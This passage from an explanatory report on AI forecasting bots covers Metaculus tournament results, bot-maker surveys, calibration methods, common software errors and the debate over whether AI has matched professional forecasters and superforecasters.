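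A developer can also try the simpler change of paying for more reasoning. In Spring 2026, Metaculus ran eight models at both standard and higher reasoning effort, and all eight scored better at the higher setting. GPT-5.1's average score rose from 4.6 to 11.3. If the setting made no difference, there would be a 1 in 256 chance of the higher setting winning all eight comparisons by luck, though this assumes the comparisons were independent, and they were not fully so because all the models answered the same questions.

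### What the surveys of bot makers found

Metaculus surveys bot makers and compares their answers with their bots' scores. It reports that 39 developers responded in Fall 2025, 29 of whom had won prizes. The Spring 2026 survey received 58 responses. Metaculus' *What AI Forecasting Strategy Works Best* covers the 48 from the main tournament and calculates correlations for the 42 bots that answered at least 100 questions.

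A correlation of +1 means that a method and the score rise together perfectly, and 0 means no relationship. Several of the strongest results from the first survey almost disappeared in the second.

| Method | Fall 2025 | Spring 2026 correlation |
|---|---|---|
| More model calls per question | Winners about 28, others 7 | +0.20 |
| More research sources | +0.42 | +0.19 |
| Combining several forecasts | 86% of winners did so | −0.19 |
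| Capping extreme forecasts | +0.48 among winners | −0.03 |
| Calculating base rates | +0.38 among winners | +0.02 |
| Checking similar questions | 34% of winners, no others | +0.34 |

For Fall 2025, the last row refers to similar questions that had already resolved. For Spring 2026, it refers to similar Metaculus questions or prediction markets.

The samples are small enough that a few bots could change the results. In Fall 2025, seven of the top 15 winners (47%) capped their forecasts, compared with four bots (29%) in the lower half.

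In Spring 2026, the strongest correlation was +0.42, for using GPT-5.4 to make the final forecast. Metaculus tested 33 features, so one or two would be expected to pass the usual 5% significance threshold by chance even if none had any effect. Four passed, but none remained significant after Metaculus corrected for the number of tests, so the results are most useful as ideas to try. Metaculus suggests adding web scraping, which had a correlation of +0.33, and improving a bot's research before its reasoning.

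The surveys also cannot show what caused a bot to do well. Only prize winners have to respond, so 62% of the Spring respondents in the analysis had won prizes, compared with 28% of all participating bot owners. A developer who calculated base rates carefully and still lost may never have replied. A team with more money can also afford more model calls, more news sources and a better model, so each will appear to help even if only one does. Poor execution can also hide a method's benefit, because the survey records whether a developer used the method but not how well.

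The results are unstable. For example, the correlation between development time and score was +0.08 in Fall 2025 and +0.32 in Spring 2026. Some top-ten bots in Fall took less than 40 hours to build, while others took more than four months of full-time work. To measure a method's effect, a developer would have to run the same bot with and without it on the same questions.

### Correcting overconfidence

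Some developers adjust the model's probability before submitting it. Platt scaling does this using past results. The developer converts each past forecast to log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), and finds the values of *a* and *b* that would have made the forecasts most accurate:

new log-odds = *a* + *b* × old log-odds

If a bot has been overconfident, *b* is below 1. With *a* = 0 and *b* = 0.8, a forecast of 95% becomes about 91%. On bot forecasts from the first half of 2025, Metaculus found that this kind of correction improved the Brier score by 0.016 for binary questions and 0.005 for multiple-choice questions. Both gains were statistically significant but small.

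Extremising, or pushing forecasts away from 50%, has a worse record when developers choose the amount by judgment. It correlated with the score at −0.30 in Spring 2026, and several bot makers tried it and dropped it. A developer with few resolved forecasts has little data for choosing either correction and may do better to leave the probabilities unchanged.

Capping forecasts is a simpler protection against serious mistakes. If a bot forecasts 99% on an event that does not happen, while the other bots forecast 10%, it loses about 450 points. A cap of 95% would reduce the loss to about 289 points, but the bot would score about 4 points less each time a 99% forecast is right. The cap therefore improves the bot's total score if more than about one in 40 of those forecasts is wrong. A bot whose 99% forecasts are right 99% of the time would lose points by using it.

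### The errors that cost the most points

Ordinary software errors can lose a bot more points than a better forecasting method gains. In a retrospective that Metaculus cites, nostreambot's author reports that the bot lost 80 points on a single question because of a mistake with units and about 150 points by missing ten questions. For comparison, 66 points separated ninth place from tenth in Spring 2026.

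A common error is to treat an open question as already resolved. One bot in the interview study had to forecast whether Google's stock would rise above a certain price. It found that the stock had been above that price before and gave a near-certain Yes. Another bot took "May 25" to mean a date in a previous year. In Metaculus' *Strategy Advice from AI Forecasting Bot Makers Spring 2026*, one developer reports losing 90 points because the bot did not assume that the event was still to come. The standard prompt includes a line to prevent this error, and anyone who writes a new prompt should keep it.

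Other errors are harder to notice. One developer added an expensive model that used up the daily budget in about four questions, after which the bot submitted 50% on everything. Another bot sometimes failed to make a forecast without reporting an error. In a third case, a bug removed part of the prompt, but the model still produced plausible answers. An alert that goes off only when the program crashes would miss all three. A developer can catch more of these errors by checking after each run that every open question has a forecast and by looking for repeated or extreme values.

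### How builders choose what to change

Most of the prize winners whom Dhawka and colleagues interviewed relied on reading their bots' output, and only two described backtesting. One team spent about half or more of its development time reading logs, while others cut back to ten minutes a day or a few hours a month once their bots were running. They usually looked for strange forecasts. One builder picked out forecasts far from the Community Prediction and asked whether the bot was "being very smart or very dumb."

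This is a good way to find obvious mistakes, but it does little to show whether a forecast of 60% should have been 70%. Small test sets have the same problem. One builder used 17 questions chosen to cover different types and found the results extremely noisy. Another repeatedly tested a bot on a question about human extinction by 2100, because the news rarely changes the answer much. That can show whether a new version behaves differently, but not whether it is more accurate.

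With so little feedback, builders often added features that did not help. One bot had six models each consider low, middle and high scenarios and then split each scenario into three more, which produced 54 predictions per question. Another weighted eight predictions by the models' stated confidence, although the models gave similar confidence scores to almost everything. Both were among the less successful bots in the study. A builder with a top-five bot said that nearly every elaborate addition had done worse than leaving the model alone.

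That builder did put a lot of work into research. For a question about the number of "Freedom Cities" on a website, the bot took a screenshot of the page and counted 29 dots on the map. It then found that the page's author had changed jobs around the time the updates stopped, and gave a 90% probability that the number would stay at 29.

The Spring 2026 survey includes a similar warning about complexity. One developer came 20th in Fall 2025 with a fairly simple bot, then added extremising, crowd forecasts, more searches and a rule against forecasting when research was thin. The bot fell to about 63rd. The developer had not tested the changes separately, so it is impossible to tell which ones hurt the bot's performance, or how much of the fall came from stronger competition. The developer advises adding one feature at a time and testing it on past questions before using it in a tournament.

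## How the best bots compare with human professionals

Metaculus' main comparison with human professionals uses a team of the tournament's best bots, usually ten. Many of these bots run on custom code, so the team's score measures how well the strongest entrants forecast rather than how well the forecasting-tools package performs. At least one member of the Spring 2026 team, nostreambot, uses the package. Hobbyists built seven of that season's top ten bots.

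### How the comparison works

The two sides share about 100 questions each season, and neither can see the other's forecasts.

Metaculus chooses the bot team by the bots' results on questions the Pros did not answer. In Spring 2026, there were 198 such questions out of 297 scored, and the ten bots with the highest total scores on them formed the team. If Metaculus had picked the team using the questions that both groups answered, some bots would have qualified through lucky guesses, and the same guesses would then have raised the team's score against the Pros.

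Metaculus then combines the forecasts on each side and calculates the head-to-head score between the two combined forecasts. If a bot didn't forecast on a question, the team forecast uses the other bots' forecasts.

The Pros and the bots work under different conditions, which could help either side. The Pros have more time and can discuss a question with one another, while the bots work separately. But the bots answer last, when they can read the latest news. The Pros may also get help from AI. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, Robert de Neufville (2026) writes that top human forecasters already use it to find information and supplement their analysis.

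### Results by season

The Pros have scored higher in all six comparisons, but the last two were very close.

| Season | Bot team's head-to-head score | 95% confidence interval | Pros significantly ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | No |
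| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 (estimate) | No |

The Summer score comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), which Metaculus released on 1 December. The interval beside it is estimated from the reported p-value, assuming the two teams again shared about 100 questions. The table has no row for Fall 2025 because Metaculus lists only a survey of bot makers for that season and no comparison with Pros.

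A score of −20.03 means the bot team gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did, on a geometric average. In Spring 2026 the difference was about 1%.

The first four seasons show no clear trend. Metaculus points out that the bots' true level could have been about −15 throughout. Some of the apparent decline in early 2025 may also reflect the numeric and multiple-choice questions Metaculus added then, on which the Pros have tended to lead by more. On binary questions alone, the bot team scored −14.8 in the second quarter of 2025, much closer to the 2024 results.

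The improvement after that is too large to be chance, because the confidence intervals for the second quarter of 2025 and Spring 2026 do not overlap. Without a Fall comparison, it is unclear whether the bots caught up gradually or all at once.

### What the last two results allow

Neither 2026 result shows that one side is better. Spring's interval runs from a Pro lead of almost five points to a bot lead of more than two. For Summer, Wilson reports a two-sided p-value of 0.935, which means that if the teams were equally accurate, a gap of at least 0.26 points in either direction would occur about 94% of the time.

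By the estimate in the table, Summer's result is less precise than Spring's because the scores varied more from question to question. A true gap of five points in either direction would fit the data, so the result does not prove that bots and professionals are equally good. The bots' gain of about one point between the two seasons could also easily be due to chance (p = 0.784).

Showing that two teams are equal to within a point would take far more questions. With the variation seen in Spring, getting an interval of one point on either side would take about 1,300 shared questions. At 100 questions a season and three seasons a year, Metaculus would need more than four years to collect them, and the bots would change in the meantime.

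The Pros did better than the bots on 64% of the Spring questions, but the overall result was nearly a tie because the bots' wins were larger. Under the log score, the more accurate forecaster can win less often. Suppose that an event has a 10% chance of happening, one forecaster says 10% and another says 5%. Nine times out of ten the event does not happen, and the second forecaster wins by about 5 points. The tenth time, the first forecaster wins by 69. The first forecaster loses most of the questions but comes out about 2 points ahead on average. The average score is therefore a better guide to accuracy than the number of wins.

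### Individual bots and Pros

The Pros have a clearer lead when everyone competes individually. In a joint ranking for Spring 2026, they would have taken the first nine places, with the bots GreeneiBot2 and Preseen-Atlas tenth and eleventh, just ahead of the last Pro. In Summer, Pros took the top four places and six of the top ten.

Metaculus considers these rankings less reliable than the team comparison because, with so many competitors, some will rank too high or too low by luck. The top Pro in Spring averaged 25.3 points per question and GreeneiBot2 averaged 20.5, but their confidence intervals overlap.

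Missed questions also lower the bots' ranks, as they do in the tournament itself. Nearly all the Pros answered 97 or more of the 99 questions. Preseen-Chestnut answered only 71 and came fifteenth, although its average of 23.2 was the fifth highest of the top twenty. With so few answers, its interval is wide, from 11 to 35, so the average could easily be too high.

Another likely reason for the Pros' strong individual results is that they can read one another's forecasts, so each Pro's answer can draw on what the others know. Each bot forecasts without input from the other bots, and Metaculus combines their answers afterward.

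### Larger teams of bots

Combining bots helps only while the added bots are good. On its own, the best bot in Spring scored −4.51 against the Pro team. Teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. A team of four scored highest, but the differences among these sizes were no larger than the noise. Scores fell as teams grew beyond ten bots, then levelled off at about 50.

Wilson found the same in Summer, when the top ten scored −0.26 and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. In a large field, the median forecast depends mostly on the average bots rather than the best ones. Someone using bots' forecasts would therefore do better to select a few bots with good records than to combine the forecasts of all of them.

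### Results by question type

In Spring 2026, the bot team did better than the Pros on numeric questions and worse on the other two types.

| Question type | Q2 2025 | Spring 2026 | Questions in Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | −14.8 | −2.51 | 63 |
| Multiple-choice | −32.9 | −5.02 | 9 |
| Numeric | −23.2 | +3.47 | 21 |

The Spring counts add up to only 93 of the 99 questions the teams shared, because Metaculus counts 27 numeric questions in the full set but gives a score for only the 21 continuous ones. The other six are probably discrete, and the bots must have scored about +1 on them for the overall average to be −1.25.

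The numeric result is the most surprising because the bots had been so far behind on numeric questions a year earlier. But it comes from only 21 questions, and Metaculus gives no confidence interval because the scores were not normally distributed. The multiple-choice result comes from only nine questions. The bots gained on the professionals in all three question types, which is better evidence of general progress than any single score is of strength in one type.

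### The FutureEval model leaderboard

Metaculus also runs a continuous leaderboard, on which AI is much further behind. It ranks single language models, each with the simple fixed prompt of the Metac Bots, on most of the open questions on the site. Metaculus compares the models' log scores on the questions they share, turns the results into a skill score and sets GPT-4o's score at zero. These were some of the scores in November 2026:

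| Forecaster | Skill score |
|---|---|
| Pro Forecasters | 34.15 |
| Community Prediction | 24.43 |
| Claude Opus 5 (high reasoning effort) | 15.92 |
| Claude Fable 5 (high reasoning effort) | 15.63 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (high reasoning effort) | 13.68 |
| GPT-5.1 (high reasoning effort) | 11.54 |
| GPT-4o | 0 |

The Pros are the higher of the two human baselines. In its May 2026 review, *AI forecasting in 2026*, Metaculus put the best model about 16 points behind the Pros and near the Community Prediction. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander puts the level of top professional forecasters at 36. Each baseline's exact level changes because it is a running average over all the questions that both humans and bots have answered.

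By November the best model was 18 points behind the Pros. The May review had extended the trend in a straight line and projected that single-prompt models would pass the Pros around June 2027. The November scores don't show the gap closing on that schedule, but the leaderboard is slow to reflect new releases because, according to Metaculus, a model appears only after it has made enough forecasts for a comparison.

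The leaderboard and the team comparison differ mainly because each leaderboard entry is a single Metac Bot, while the bot team combines ten of the most successful bots, most of which do far more research than a Metac Bot.

These differences may not explain the whole gap. Metaculus estimated in Fall 2025 that good scaffolding adds 5 to 11 points, which would put Claude Opus 5's score at 21 to 27. Combining the top ten bots instead of using only the best added about three points in Spring, and a similar gain would bring the score to about 24 to 30, still below the Pros' 34.15. Part of the remaining gap may come from differences in the questions, since the leaderboard covers most of the site and the human baselines go back to the leaderboard's first model. Scaffolding may also add more points now, and several people in the field told Alexander that the Fall estimate was too low.

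The leaderboard is the more relevant measure for someone who plans to run the template bot with a strong model, while the team comparison better shows what AI forecasting can achieve with more work.

### ForecastBench and the dispute over parity

ForecastBench, a separate benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. All its questions are binary. Half are generated automatically from data series such as stock prices and counts of armed conflicts, and the rest come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, including Metaculus.

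Earlier claims that AI had matched top humans relied heavily on backtests. For example, AIA Forecaster had a Brier score of 0.108 on resolved ForecastBench questions, compared with 0.111 for the superforecasters (lower is better). Its developers acknowledged that some later information had leaked into the searches. They also tested it on 64 live markets, too few to show whether it was more or less accurate than the market consensus. In its May review, Metaculus did not accept such results as proof of parity.

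ForecastBench's own leaderboard uses questions whose answers nobody knows yet. In October 2025, the superforecasters still clearly led it, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model. The institute projected that AI would catch up around November 2026.

The Forecasting Research Institute announced likely parity four months before that date, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters (one-sided p = 0.41), as were entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. On the market questions, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast, which no AI system had done before. The institute considers these questions the better test of human-like skill because they often require judgment about one-off events.

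The finding has the same limit as Metaculus' results, since a failure to detect a difference does not prove there is none. It also has a weaker human benchmark. The institute last collected superforecasts in 2024 and compares them with today's AI using a statistical adjustment that it says becomes less reliable over time.

In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects to the comparison. It argues that ForecastBench relied on old forecasts and had the superforecasters work largely alone, with little updating. Teamwork and frequent updates are central to their usual method, and research from the Good Judgment Project found that teams were more accurate than individuals.

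The company also argues that the questions are unlike the ones decision-makers ask. One "market" question was whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup. Good Judgment's clients ask about new geopolitical situations and emerging risks, which often have little data. A system that is very good at looking up statistics could do well on ForecastBench but much less well on the clients' questions.

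Its last objection is that AI systems may be copying the markets. In an earlier test, GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. *The copier line*, an August 2026 analysis, found that 442 of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench scored worse than the market price they saw, and none demonstrably beat it. A bot that repeated the price would have outscored most of the field, so a high rank on these questions is poor evidence of independent judgment.

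The Metaculus comparison avoids some of these problems because the Pros make new forecasts every season and can discuss and revise them. Good Judgment praises this fresh human benchmark and cites the Pros' lead "by a large margin" to support its case. The Pros did lead by that much in the seasons up to mid-2025, but their lead has since almost disappeared. Good Judgment's point about the questions also applies to Metaculus, because nearly all the tournament questions resolve within a few months.

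The Forecasting Research Institute had listed the age of its human forecasts as one of its caveats, and planned a new superforecaster round and new question types for autumn 2026. Good Judgment expects that another round of the same kind won't fix the basic problem. It would prefer an open contest with regular updates and questions from real decision-makers.

After talking to people at the institute, Alexander still holds in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that AI equals or beats top humans on traditional forecasting questions. He thinks the main uncertainty is how far this success extends to other kinds of questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Much of Good Judgment's objection therefore still applies, since decision-makers often need to know what a choice will lead to.

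### The Metaculus Cup

Bots also compete with the public in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament of about 50 to 60 questions. In Summer 2025, a bot from Mantic came eighth out of 549, the first to reach the top ten, according to a press article quoted in Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *Computers are beating humans at predicting future outcomes* (2025). Wilson advised caution at the time because there were few questions and most entrants were amateurs.

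In the Spring 2026 Cup, people took the first two places and a bot from the company Preseen came third. In the middle of the Summer 2026 Cup, on 20 August, bots held five of the top ten places:

| Place on 20 August 2026 | Forecaster | Type | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | laertes | Bot | 660.6 |
| 2 | benshindel | Human | 620.6 |
| 3 | Hippopotamus_bartholomeus | Human | 587.6 |
| 4 | cassi | Bot | 556.7 |
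| 5 | manticAI | Bot | 533.0 |

These were interim standings, which later questions could still change. De Neufville, who reported them and works with Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches. Luck is less likely to explain five bots in the top ten than one, but bots that use similar models may all be right or wrong on the same questions, so their successes are not fully independent.

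Metaculus' single-prompt bots have done less well against committed human forecasters. In the Spring 2026 Cup, one using Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked 33rd among the 54 entrants who forecast on more than three-quarters of the questions, which put it in the lower half. It also ranked 33rd among all 1,130 entrants, in the top 3%, but many entrants answer only a few questions, which keeps their totals low.
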